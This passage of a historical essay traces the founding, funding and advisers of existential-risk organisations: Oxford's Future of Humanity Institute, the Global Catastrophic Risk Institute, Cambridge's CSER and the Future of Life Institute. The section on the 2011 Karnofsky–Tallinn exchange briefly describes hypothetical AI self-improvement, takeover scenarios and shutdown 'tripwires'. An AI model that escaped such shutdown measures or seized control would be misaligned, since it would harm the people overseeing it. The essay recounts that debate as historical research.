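The institute closed on 16 April 2024, although it had money and its subject was more prominent than ever. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had given it £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Much of this was never spent. Sandberg says this was because the Faculty had limited administrative capacity to hire people and later stopped hiring for the institute altogether.

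He describes the last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. Its largest team, which studied the governance of AI, left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation. Many junior researchers also left, and in late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of those who remained.

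404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes the institute's closing notice, which gives the same account in milder words, citing "administrative headwinds". Both accounts come from the institute's side, and Sandberg warns readers that his is not unbiased. The final report also quotes Bostrom comparing the institute's own administrators very favourably with typical university ones. If the staff often spoke this way, the Faculty may have had complaints too. Outside critics objected to the institute's ideas. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* associates the institute with effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism, which it calls an "interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies".

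Whatever the Faculty's reasons, it could close the institute because the institute was part of the university and had no governing board of its own. MIRI's directors could repeatedly abandon strategies without losing their organisation, because nobody above them could decline to renew the staff's contracts. Bostrom had a prestigious host, a bestselling book and a donor willing to fund years of work, but none of these gave him control over appointments.

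### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute: no rich patron

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, who launched the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, came from outside the transhumanist circles. They met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risks of every kind, from chemicals to earthquakes. The institute's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* traces the idea for the institute to a conversation between them at the society's 2010 annual meeting.

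The founders of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had no wealthy backer like James Martin or Peter Thiel, and the institute's structure reflects this. Barrett was its director of research while also working as a senior risk analyst elsewhere, according to Futurism's *These Researchers Want to Prepare Us for the Post-Apocalypse*. Legally, the institute is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor, according to the institute's website. A fiscal sponsor lends small groups its charitable status, so donors can deduct their gifts from tax and the founders need not set up their own charity.

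Baum and Barrett chose questions familiar to risk analysts. One was what the survivors of a catastrophe would eat and how they would keep warm and rebuild. The answers help to determine whether the harm is temporary or permanent, which matters to the institute because it concentrates on catastrophes that could do major permanent harm. Baum (2015) told effective altruists that they often misunderstood the institute's use of "global catastrophic risk", which is close to what others call existential risk.

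Its advisers are colleagues who are not widely known but could find the mistakes in a draft on nuclear or biological risk. When Barrett took a job at the US Department of Homeland Security, he became a senior adviser to the institute he had co-founded. He joined Gary Ackerman, who studies terrorism, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been an administrator at Bostrom's institute before helping to set up the Cambridge centre.

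Without a patron or famous names, the institute stayed small but gained some standing among specialists. In October 2013 the charity evaluator GiveWell, then considering whether to support work on catastrophic risks, interviewed Baum about how likely those risks were and which organisations worked on several of them (GiveWell, *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013*, 2013). The institute also stayed open after Bostrom's much richer one closed. Baum was still the institute's executive director in July 2026, and had come to see the possible loss of American democracy as a threat to the country comparable to an extreme catastrophe (Baum 2026).

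### Jaan Tallinn: reader, donor, adviser

Tallinn told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2008 or possibly 2007. Many of them were on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that people at Bostrom's institute had started in November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts were mixed in with those of the economist Robin Hanson and had long comment threads, so Tallinn wrote software to make them readable. It put Yudkowsky's posts in chronological order, added notes on whether each link was worth following, and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying.

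Tallinn read for most of a year before deciding that "this man can write faster than I can read" and sending him an email, which began "i'm jaan, one of the founding engineers of skype". They met in 2009 at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, near San Francisco, and talked for four hours. Popular Science reports that Tallinn then wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000, and that by 2018 he had given it over $600,000 more. Nobody had courted him as a donor, and the writing that persuaded him was free to read.

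Tallinn soon began to speak for the cause too. The entrepreneur Nathan Labenz remembers first meeting him in about 2010, when Tallinn gave a talk at a Singularity Summit. By May 2011 Tallinn was acting as an adviser, whether or not he had the title. GiveWell was assessing the Singularity Institute as a charity, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky phoned Tallinn to ask what he saw in it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

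In the edited record of their conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn, a donor, told Karnofsky, a possible funder, that he knew little about the institute's research output. He thought its greatest contribution was pointing out the problem at all. He wanted it to build practical safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI that behaved unexpectedly, and he thought it had enough money for its existing work. Karnofsky said he could not see the technical credentials he would expect from people working on AI. Tallinn replied that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch that the institute's people were very intelligent and understood the problems they had to solve.

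Karnofsky's main doubt was whether the institute's research would matter even if the danger was real. He imagined an AI that worked like Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. Such a program could predict and report the results of any action, and its users would decide what to do. If the first very powerful AI was of this kind, research on giving an independent machine safe goals would be largely irrelevant.

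Over the following week Tallinn replied by email with three cases. In the first, the program is too weak to predict what changes to its own code would do, so it is not much more capable than its makers and no sudden takeover follows. In the second, it can predict those effects and uses them to improve itself, and its power grows out of control. In the third, it could improve itself but does not. Tallinn thought this last case unstable because anyone could attach a trivial program that repeatedly queried it for the best next step towards some goal and then carried out that step. His example was a program that queried it for what data to send over the internet to remove as much oxygen as possible from the atmosphere.

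Karnofsky agreed that such a system would be enormously dangerous, but he was more afraid that a person would use it to seize power, and he thought research on friendly AI would do little to stop that. Tallinn conceded that the research would not help much once the world had reached that point, but thought it could still make a safe AI more likely to arrive first.

*GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a post about the exchange, quotes Karnofsky as still disagreeing with the institute's approach. He said their differences had more to do with philosophy, and with guesses about how people would use AI, than with computer science or programming. This limited what Tallinn's endorsement could achieve, because he had vouched for the staff as an experienced programmer, and programmers were not especially qualified to settle Karnofsky's remaining doubts.

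Tallinn's reputation worked better with other people, at least by his own account. In Effective Altruism's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018), he said he had looked for bugs in the arguments of "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute", as he would in code. When he found none, he lent the arguments the "brand" he had acquired at Skype, because people would not take them seriously without one. Labenz, his interviewer, said Tallinn had taken ideas to places where the people who thought of them might not have been welcome.

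## Why did a philosopher, an astronomer and a software engineer found a centre in Cambridge?

In the summer of 2011 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher of science who was about to take up the Bertrand Russell chair at Cambridge. Price asked what he did these days, and Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the dangers of AI. He added that in his pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease.

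Price already knew the idea that machines might improve themselves until they far surpassed people. But, as he wrote in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), he had never met anyone who found it as urgent as Tallinn did, let alone someone from the software business with "their feet so firmly on the ground". In early 2013 he still had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi. But Tallinn's career had helped persuade Price to look into the subject, much as Tallinn hoped his Skype "brand" would. They founded the centre to try to get scientists in general to look into it too.

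Price also knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, who had been warning about dangerous technologies for years. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden 2015), a profile of the centre, reports that Price and Rees planned for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that all three could meet, and that they agreed at that meeting to set up a centre. The lecture was probably "The intelligence stairway", which Tallinn gave for the university's Centre for Science and Policy on 1 February 2012. Price dates the first plans to conversations that spring.

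### Three founders with different fears

Tallinn worried most about AI, while Rees was more afraid of biotechnology and had publicly offered to bet that a biological disaster would claim about a million victims. Hebden credits Rees with the centre's broad scope, which soon included synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate).

Price defined existential risks as catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", meaning they come from human technology. This left out natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which Bostrom's definition covers. Price excluded them because he thought scientists had studied natural risks fairly well and that these were probably smaller.

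He claimed no great expertise in AI, and his argument for worrying about it was general. Human intelligence evolved under tight limits. The brain has to fit through the birth canal, for example, and run on the energy in a person's food. Its powers have hardly changed for many thousands of years, and they explain why people dominate other species. Engineers do not face the same limits, so they may one day build machines that are much better than people at controlling their surroundings.

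Some critics replied that computers would never write philosophy or appreciate beauty. Price thought this was beside the point, because an automated furniture factory that took over the resources people need to live would be dangerous even if it did neither. Others doubted that machines could ever match human intelligence. Price asked them at what point in the evolution from fish to humans biology had done something that no machine could do.

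The argument suggests that there is no obvious obstacle to such machines, but it gives no date or probability. Price accepted this and borrowed Tallinn's comparison of precautions against AI to a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if an accident is unlikely.

### The reputational counterweight

In a conversation in spring 2012, Price remarked to Rees that people thought some of the subjects they wanted to study were "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but said that this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be getting too little attention as a result. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that from then on the founders thought the centre could be a "reputational counterweight", using the standing of Cambridge and of their "distinguished supporters and collaborators" to move neglected subjects from the fringes towards respectability.

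Price wrote this ten years later, but the founders said much the same at the time. In a June 2012 statement, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), they said they wanted to use a little of Cambridge's brainpower, and of the reputation built on its "scientific pre-eminence", to help humanity survive. That November, Hui's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) quoted Price as saying that the danger from AI "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern" and that the founders wanted to push the issue forward among respectable scientists.

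The founders reasoned that nobody knew how serious the risks were, and that nobody would find out if scientists avoided the subject for fear of embarrassment. Price called this avoidance "an additional danger" in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the project. Investigating a harmless technology wastes some time and money, but wrongly dismissing a warning about a lethal one may leave no chance to correct the mistake.

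The advisory board was part of this plan from the start. Price told Hebden that the founders had "deliberately built" it with an emphasis on extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Hans Bethe also valued the Bulletin's Sponsors mainly for what they symbolised. The Bulletin used its Sponsors to show the public that scientists were concerned. Price also needed to win over other scientists, because they largely decide which subjects are respectable.

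Famous supporters can win attention for a bad idea as easily as for a good one. The founders knew this, and in a later grant application they conceded that far more fringe proposals fail than succeed. They argued that scientists usually sort the good ideas from the bad in the end, but that with an extreme risk the delay could be extremely harmful. On this view, eminent supporters help get an idea tested sooner, but their support is not evidence that it is true.

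The plan therefore depends on the centre also being willing to say which fears are groundless. Price saw part of its task as finding out which risks "could safely be left on the sidelines". But people who have used their reputations to get a subject taken seriously have some reason to be slow to dismiss it.

### Who joined, and when

By 29 June 2012 the project had a website and eight advisers, but no staff and no money for research. Three of the advisers were philosophers and none was a computer scientist, even though AI was the subject that had brought Price and Tallinn together.

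| On the board by | Adviser | Field |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | David Spiegelhalter | Statistics and the public understanding of risk |
| June 2012 | Tim Crane | Philosophy |
| June 2012 | David Cleevely | Telecommunications and science policy |
| June 2012 | Nick Bostrom | Philosophy |
| June 2012 | David Chalmers | Philosophy |
| June 2012 | George Church | Genetics |
| June 2012 | Max Tegmark | Physics |
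| June 2012 | Jonathan Wiener | Law and environmental policy |
| January 2013 | Stephen Hawking | Cosmology |
| September 2013 | Robert May | Ecology and infectious disease; former UK chief scientist |
| September 2013 | Partha Dasgupta | Economics |
| May 2014 | Peter Singer | Ethics |
| May 2014 | Stuart Russell | Computer science |
| September 2014 | Elon Musk | Business (Tesla and SpaceX) |

Several of the later dates are only the latest on which the person could have joined. On 8 January 2013, Hawking's 71st birthday, Vice reported that he had joined. In its *Note on Stephen Hawking* (2018), CSER thanked him for support from 2011 onwards, before the three founders had met to plan, so either he encouraged one of them early or the date is a mistake. The centre welcomed Singer and Russell together in an undated notice, but a notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) already described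 Russell as a board member on 6 May 2014. The University of Auckland's blog post *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014), dated 1 September, mentions Musk, and CSER wrote that October that he had joined "several months ago".

The centre gave different reasons for welcoming these last recruits. CSER introduced Russell as the co-author of what is considered the foremost AI textbook and said he would advise its researchers on developing advanced AI safely. Its notice on Musk listed his companies and mentioned that he had spoken about global risks, including AI, but CSER announced no task for him.

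### An announcement before there was a centre

The University of Cambridge announced the "proposed" centre on 25 November 2012, before the centre had produced any research. The university said it would open the following year and that eminent people in science, policy, law, risk and computing were "signing up to become advisors".

The centre received heavy press coverage before it existed. According to a LessWrong thread, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, Google News listed 119 sources within about two days. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then still at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, explained there that the founders had run a deliberate "media splash" campaign. He said the centre had published nothing because "nobody's employed" and the founders were still collecting seed money.

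Much of the coverage was what Price had hoped to avoid. One reader went through 16 of the stories and found that eight carried a picture from the *Terminator* films and 11 mentioned them in the text. The sample was small, and readers of the thread had not picked it at random. Only the *New Scientist* article had neither a picture nor any reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Register, a technology news site, wrote about Cambridge "boffins" and the "RISE of the MACHINES". But the university had partly invited this treatment. Its announcement began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who foresaw an "ultra-intelligent machine" in 1965, and mentioned that he had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*.

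The reputations of Cambridge and the founders had therefore brought the subject to a very large audience, but it still looked almost as much like science fiction as before. Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought it useful that the term "existential risk" was reaching people at all, and another reader noted that Bostrom's institute and the Singularity Institute seldom got this kind of attention.

Nearly a year later, journalists were still leading with the centre's most famous adviser, Stephen Hawking. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* (2013) reported on a speech Rees gave at the British Science Festival in Newcastle, and asked why Bruce Willis, who saves the world from an asteroid in *Armageddon*, was not on the team. Further down, the article described the centre as "so far a loose coalition of scholars".

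### Three years of looking for money

Tallinn's seed donation paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach, the writing of grant applications and part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. Price had approached the Oxford institute after the announcement to propose joint applications. In 2013 the institute lent Ó hÉigeartaigh to Cambridge as acting manager while he kept his job in Oxford. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities agreed to host the project and help with its administration.

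In January 2013, the founders submitted their first large funding bid, "A New Science of Existential Risk", asking the European Research Council for enough to run a research programme for five years. Bostrom was a partner, as was Dasgupta, whom they had brought in for the bid. It passed the first two rounds. In September, Rees told The Independent that he hoped to announce major funding before the end of the year, but the council rejected the bid in the final round.

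CSER said afterwards that the reviewers had ranked the proposal highly. A second application, to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, also failed. The applicants thought the European bid had always been unlikely to succeed, because they were asking for a lot of money for work outside the traditional academic disciplines. Bostrom's institute had overcome this obstacle in 2005 with James Martin's money, and for the time being the Cambridge founders also had to depend on private donors. Matt Wage, an effective altruist who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, the managing director of a New York investment fund, added to Tallinn's money so that the work could continue for another year.

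The centre still needed money despite its well-known advisers. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden in April 2015 that people wrongly assumed a university would pay for any centre with famous names behind it. By then he had raised enough to hire three researchers, but the centre had no premises of its own.

The centre had held some serious events, however. In early 2015 it began a monthly seminar series with a debate on experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause at least 2,000 deaths on average, because a leak was unlikely but could kill more than a billion people. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had co-written one of the original bird flu studies, answered that the work was essential for knowing which mutations to fear and whether vaccines would work against them. As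 Price had proposed, the centre was putting a disputed danger before people who could judge it, and it let them hear the case for the research as well.

The large grant finally came in 2015. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* page records an award of $2,744,668 for a project that Price directed from October 2015 to September 2018. One of the application's five parts was about the role of reputation in science, and it led to a workshop at Trinity College in 2017. The organisers invited researchers they called their "mavericks" to describe working in controversial fields, including AI risk, nanotechnology risk and cold fusion. Price had been writing about cold fusion since 2015.

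Other funders were changing their minds around the same time. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded the Oxford and Cambridge centres a joint £1 million, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). In August the European Research Council, which had rejected the joint bid, gave Bostrom €2 million for research on decisions about speculative catastrophic threats (Oxford Martin School, *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats*, 2015).

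The largest sum went to a new body, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which would study the long-term effects of AI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge about $15 million over ten years for it in December 2015. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) names Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as the new centre's leaders. Price became its academic director in 2016. The existential-risk centre he had co-founded grew from one researcher in September 2015 to eight by August 2016.

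The famous names on the advisory board may have helped bring in this money, but they do not seem to have been decisive. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did much of the fundraising, wrote in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) that the centre's first successful grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, due in part to its "initial reputational resources, leadership, and opportunities". Those resources included Price's chair and Rees's standing as well as the advisory board. If Hawking's or Church's name had mattered most, the first grants would probably have leaned towards physics or genetics.

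### What the advisers did for the centre

The advisers' most visible activity was speaking in public. When The Independent covered Rees's speech, Spiegelhalter illustrated the fragility of modern systems by saying that riots would begin about 48 hours after the food supply failed. In May 2014 Hawking, Tegmark and Russell joined the physicist Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the possible risks of AI, and the university identified the first three as advisers to the centre. Neither case shows that the centre asked for this help, or that it would have gone without it if the men had not been advisers. Tegmark, for example, was founding the Future of Life Institute that year and might have spoken out anyway.

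Some Cambridge academics did research with the centre's staff. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2016 update, the zoologist Bill Sutherland, another of the centre's advisers, was working with the researcher Bonnie Wintle on methods for spotting new threats early and combining experts' judgements. They had already published one paper. Dasgupta was working with the philosopher Simon Beard on population ethics, which asks how to weigh the lives of people who may never exist. Because Sutherland and Dasgupta worked in Cambridge, they could easily meet the centre's researchers. Russell's largest known contribution was to the spin-off, for which he ran a partner group at Berkeley and Bostrom ran one at Oxford.

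Dasgupta did the most, although he was not only an adviser but also chair of the centre's management board. In May 2014 he helped organise a workshop on sustainability at the Vatican, and afterwards he urged Pope Francis in person to talk about climate change in his speeches. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* case study, the workshop led to a Vatican report that partly informed *Laudato si'*, the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment.

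British universities write such case studies for a national assessment that affects their funding, so they have a strong incentive to claim as much as they can. The conversation and documents cited here are at least specific. But the centre had not yet hired its first postdoctoral researcher when Dasgupta met the Pope, and it is hard to see what it contributed beyond its connection with Dasgupta. Climate change was also already a well-known subject that did not need a counterweight. Paid researchers and students were responsible for most of the other achievements in the case study. For example, staff helped to create a parliamentary group for future generations after a doctoral student co-wrote a paper recommending one.

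The record is thinner for Hawking. In its note on his death, the centre thanks him for helping to "get us off the ground" and for continuing to serve on the board, but mentions no particular piece of advice. Musk's best-known gift was for a programme that the Future of Life Institute, not the centre, was to administer. CSER (2015) announced it in January 2015 under the headline "CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme". The centre had helped to organise the conference that preceded the gift, which was funded by Tallinn. At that point Musk, the centre's best-known business adviser, was giving it publicity.

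### The centre up to 2026

The first grants were due to run out in September 2018, and most of them did not allow the centre to hire administrators. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the centre again, with a smaller award. The foundation's *Explore the projects we've funded* lists $1,606,435 for "A Science of Global Risk", beginning in 2019. The new project aimed to study global risks together, on the grounds that a pandemic, for instance, will not happen in isolation.

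Since 2023 the centre has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Centre for the Future of Intelligence also belongs to it, so Price's two projects are again in the same institute, as the centre's *About us* page explains. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) grant page records a recommended $1 million. According to the page, the funder's support paid for a full five-year director's post, and the centre could not have recruited a director of Connelly's calibre without that support. Tallinn sits on the Future of Life Institute's governing board, so eleven years after the founding the centre's leadership still depended partly on an organisation that one of its founders helped to run.

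The centre has continued to attract famous people, though not always as advisers. The historian Yuval Harari, author of *Sapiens*, joined as a research fellow in March 2024, according to CSER's *Matt Connelly on Something you should know podcast* (2024). Bostrom's institute closed a month later. Like the institute, the Cambridge centre does not control its own appointments, but it remains part of its university.

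S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who also holds a post at the University of Helsinki, took over as director in 2025, after Connelly had stayed for less than five years. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* (2026) reports that the centre launched a free textbook and online course on nuclear weapons with Helsinki in May 2026. Nuclear war had always been taken seriously as a subject, and Rees had long supported the Bulletin's work on it. Amadae's reason for returning to it is that a generation of researchers and arms-control experts has "passed on", leaving too few people who understand the danger.

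## How did the Future of Life Institute recruit its famous advisers?

Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been advising the Cambridge centre for at least a year and a half when he decided, in January 2014, to start the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Unlike Price and Rees, he had no university backing the project, and most of his co-founders were unknown to the public. But by 2017 the institute's advisers included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. At least nine of the 15 advisers on its 2024 list either worked at the same university as one of the founders or already had a role at the Cambridge centre.

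### A resolution, a Skype call and two sushi dinners

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) traces the institute to his New Year's resolution for 2014, which was to stop complaining about problems unless he had thought seriously about what he could do to help. One of his complaints was that people did not take AI safety seriously. That January he was promoting his first book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, a physics book with a chapter on his worry that technology was growing in power faster than people were learning to manage it. During the tour, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a graduate student at Boston University, planned a charity. She insisted on a positive name, as different as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". Bostrom's institute was already called the Future of Humanity Institute, so they chose the Future of Life Institute.

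The other three founders joined within about two weeks. On 22 January the couple had dinner in Santa Cruz with Anthony Aguirre, an old friend and a physicist at the university there, and persuaded him to take part. The following week, in London, Tegmark visited DeepMind, an AI company that Google had just bought for about $650 million. He left with a strong feeling that the company's attempt to "solve intelligence" might succeed. The next evening he described the plan to Jaan Tallinn over Skype. Tallinn knew DeepMind well. He had once been a director there on behalf of investors, according to his conference profile, SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*. Within an hour he agreed to give the new institute up to $100,000 a year.

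Tegmark still wanted someone to lead a team of young volunteers. He chose Victoria Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student who had founded the Citadel, a shared house for about a dozen idealists who wanted reason to play a larger part in the world. The Tegmarks invited her to their home for sushi, and by his account the institute existed by the end of the meal.

That dinner probably took place in early February, but other accounts date the founding later. Wikipedia gives March 2014, and the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* gives May, the month of the public launch. Tegmark has also given two different years for his resolution. He said on the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he made it on 1 January 2015 and that it led to the institute and its first conference, in Puerto Rico (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). But by then the institute had been public for seven months,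 and the conference opened the next day, so the book's date must be right.

Volunteers ran the institute at first, with Krakovna coordinating them. Dozens of students, professors and other people from around Boston came to the Tegmarks' house to suggest projects, and the institute took up the highest-rated ideas. It was still recruiting volunteers and younger scholars locally several years later. Some volunteers stayed, including Richard Mallah, who helped prepare for the first conference in 2014 and is now the institute's principal AI safety strategist.

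The founders celebrated the institute's incorporation, again with sushi, on 23 May 2014. The next evening they launched it in a packed lecture hall at MIT, with a discussion of the benefits and risks of future technology. Alan Alda, who had presented science programmes on television as well as acting, was the moderator. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, lists the speakers and their subjects:

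- George Church, a Harvard geneticist, on synthetic biology
- Ting Wu, also a Harvard geneticist, on personal genetics
- Andrew McAfee, of MIT's Center for Digital Business, on the wealth and inequality that new machines might bring
- Frank Wilczek, an MIT physicist and Nobel laureate, on AI in the near term and autonomous weapons
- Tallinn, on AI in the long term

Church and Wu were speaking about their own field, but Wilczek, who had won his Nobel Prize for work on the force that holds atomic nuclei together, was speaking outside his. Two of the five subjects were about AI, but nobody on the panel was an AI researcher.

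A few days earlier, the Future of Humanity Institute had advertised the event, describing Tallinn, Church, Alda and Wilczek as "board members". Only Tallinn sat on the Future of Life Institute's governing board. The other three were presumably advisers by then. If so, Tegmark had started recruiting when the institute's only public activity was publishing one article. Wu and McAfee spoke at the launch but do not appear on the later list of advisers.

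### Who the advisers were

The Future of Life Institute named 15 advisers on its website in 2024. More of them came from physics and astronomy than from any other field.

| Field | Number | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | 6 | Sandra Faber, Alan Guth, Stephen Hawking, Saul Perlmutter, Martin Rees, Frank Wilczek |
| AI research | 2 | Francesca Rossi, Stuart Russell |
| Acting and science communication | 2 | Alan Alda, Morgan Freeman |
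| Genetics | 1 | George Church |
| Neuroscience | 1 | Christof Koch |
| Economics | 1 | Erik Brynjolfsson |
| Philosophy | 1 | Nick Bostrom |
| Business | 1 | Elon Musk |

The institute has worked mainly on AI, but only two of its 15 advisers were AI researchers. It has also campaigned on nuclear weapons, and none of the advisers specialised in them. Others could advise on narrower subjects, such as Church on engineered organisms and Brynjolfsson on how automation affects jobs.

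The two actors, Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman, were there because they could explain technical arguments to millions of people, though neither could check one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Alan Alda* profile, Alda had spent over 20 years helping the public understand science and had helped found a university centre that teaches scientists to communicate. According to its *Morgan Freeman* profile, Freeman had narrated *Through the Wormhole*, a television series about science, since 2010.

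The board's membership seems to have changed very little over the years. In 2017 it had 14 members, 13 men and one woman, according to the 2018 version of the Wikipedia article. Hawking's death in March 2018 would have left 13. In March 2022 Wikipedia again gave the number as 14 and named two women, Faber and Rossi. The 2024 page lists 15 people, 13 of them men, because it still includes Hawking. These figures fit a board on which one man died and one woman joined in seven years, but Wikipedia's editors may have been slow to update the total, and one man could have replaced another without affecting the count.

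### Colleagues, co-authors and the Cambridge board

Tegmark and Aguirre could find many of the advisers among their colleagues. Like Tegmark, Guth and Wilczek were physicists at MIT. Brynjolfsson, co-author of *The Second Machine Age*, taught at MIT's business school. Faber was an astronomer at Santa Cruz, where Aguirre worked.

In 2005, Tegmark and Aguirre had also founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which funds research on basic questions in physics and cosmology. They therefore had years of experience running a small charity and dealing with eminent physicists. The new institute had the same division between directors and advisers as FQxI. Tegmark's book does not credit FQxI with supplying any particular adviser. FQxI probably helped mainly by giving the two men experience and a wide circle of acquaintances.

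Before the institute's launch, Tegmark and three of its advisers, Hawking, Russell and Wilczek, wrote "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", which the *Huffington Post* published on 19 April 2014. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a new film about AI. The article was the institute's first project, and Tegmark believes it helped to start the public debate on AI. He was setting up the advisory board at the same time, so it is unclear whether the article brought in the advisers or the other way round. Either is plausible, because a busy scientist who has just signed an article on the dangers of AI commits to little more by becoming an adviser, and an existing adviser is an obvious person to ask for a signature.

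Hawking and Russell also advised the Cambridge centre. The centre shared more well-known supporters with the institute than any other organisation did, and the institute may have found them there.

| Person | Role at the Future of Life Institute | Role at the Cambridge centre |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder and director | Co-founder |
| Max Tegmark | Co-founder and director | Adviser by June 2012 |
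| Martin Rees | Adviser | Co-founder |
| Nick Bostrom | Adviser | Adviser by June 2012 |
| George Church | Adviser | Adviser by June 2012 |
| Stephen Hawking | Adviser | Adviser by January 2013 |
| Stuart Russell | Adviser | Adviser by May 2014 |
| Elon Musk | Adviser | Adviser by September 2014 |

The people involved had so many connections to one another that it is often impossible to tell which one led to an invitation. Tallinn is the obvious link. When the new institute opened, CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) described him as a founder of CSER and Church as a CSER adviser. But Tegmark did not need Tallinn to introduce him to these people, as he had been on CSER's advisory board with Church and Bostrom since at least 2012. CSER still called him an adviser after *Life 3.0* came out in 2017. Church also worked a short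 distance from MIT.

The overlap also makes the two organisations' support look broader than it was. The 14 people known to have joined the Cambridge board by September 2014 and the 15 on the institute's 2024 page make 29 names, but only 24 people, because Bostrom, Church, Hawking, Russell and Musk are on both lists. Tegmark and Rees had each founded one of the two organisations, and Bostrom had founded the Oxford institute. Excluding these three leaves 21 outsiders, eight fewer than the number of names.

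The repeated names are still informative, because a person who agrees to join a second board of this kind presumably does not regret joining the first. But Hawking's support for both organisations reflected only one scientist's judgement that the subject mattered.

### The approach to Elon Musk

Tegmark describes Musk's recruitment in more detail than any other adviser's. On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Tegmark contacted Musk and spoke to him by phone a few weeks later, feeling "quite nervous and starstruck". During the call Musk agreed to join the Scientific Advisory Board and attend the Puerto Rico conference, and said he might pay for an AI safety research programme. They first met in person two months later, when Musk came to MIT to speak at a symposium on space.

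According to Tegmark, Musk "appeared on our radar" with that tweet. This is slightly puzzling, because in October 2014 the Cambridge centre wrote that Musk had joined its board "several months ago". If that means July or earlier, Musk and Tegmark were both advisers to the centre, which Tallinn had co-founded, before Musk wrote the tweet. Tegmark may not have noticed, or the centre may have been exaggerating and had also approached Musk in August. Either way, both organisations recruited him within a few months of each other, and his tweet had praised a book by one of the Cambridge advisers.

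Hawking and Wilczek could offer their names and some of their time, but Tegmark hoped from the first call that Musk would also pay for research. Musk did so the following January, with a gift of $10 million. The advisory seat had given him a place in the organisation before he donated anything. Tallinn had also promised money early, but he became a founder and director, with a vote.

Tegmark took a different approach with most AI researchers. That autumn he called large numbers of them himself to invite them to Puerto Rico, hoping that once enough had accepted, the others would want to come. Well-known members of an advisory board attract others in a similar way, but a researcher who accepted this invitation had to turn up and discuss the subject with people who might disagree.

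In his account of the founding, Tegmark does not explain how Koch, Perlmutter, Rossi or Freeman came to join. Popular science may have connected him with the actors, since he was writing and speaking about cosmology for general audiences, and Alda had worked with the physicist Brian Greene on an annual science festival since 2008.

### What the advisers did

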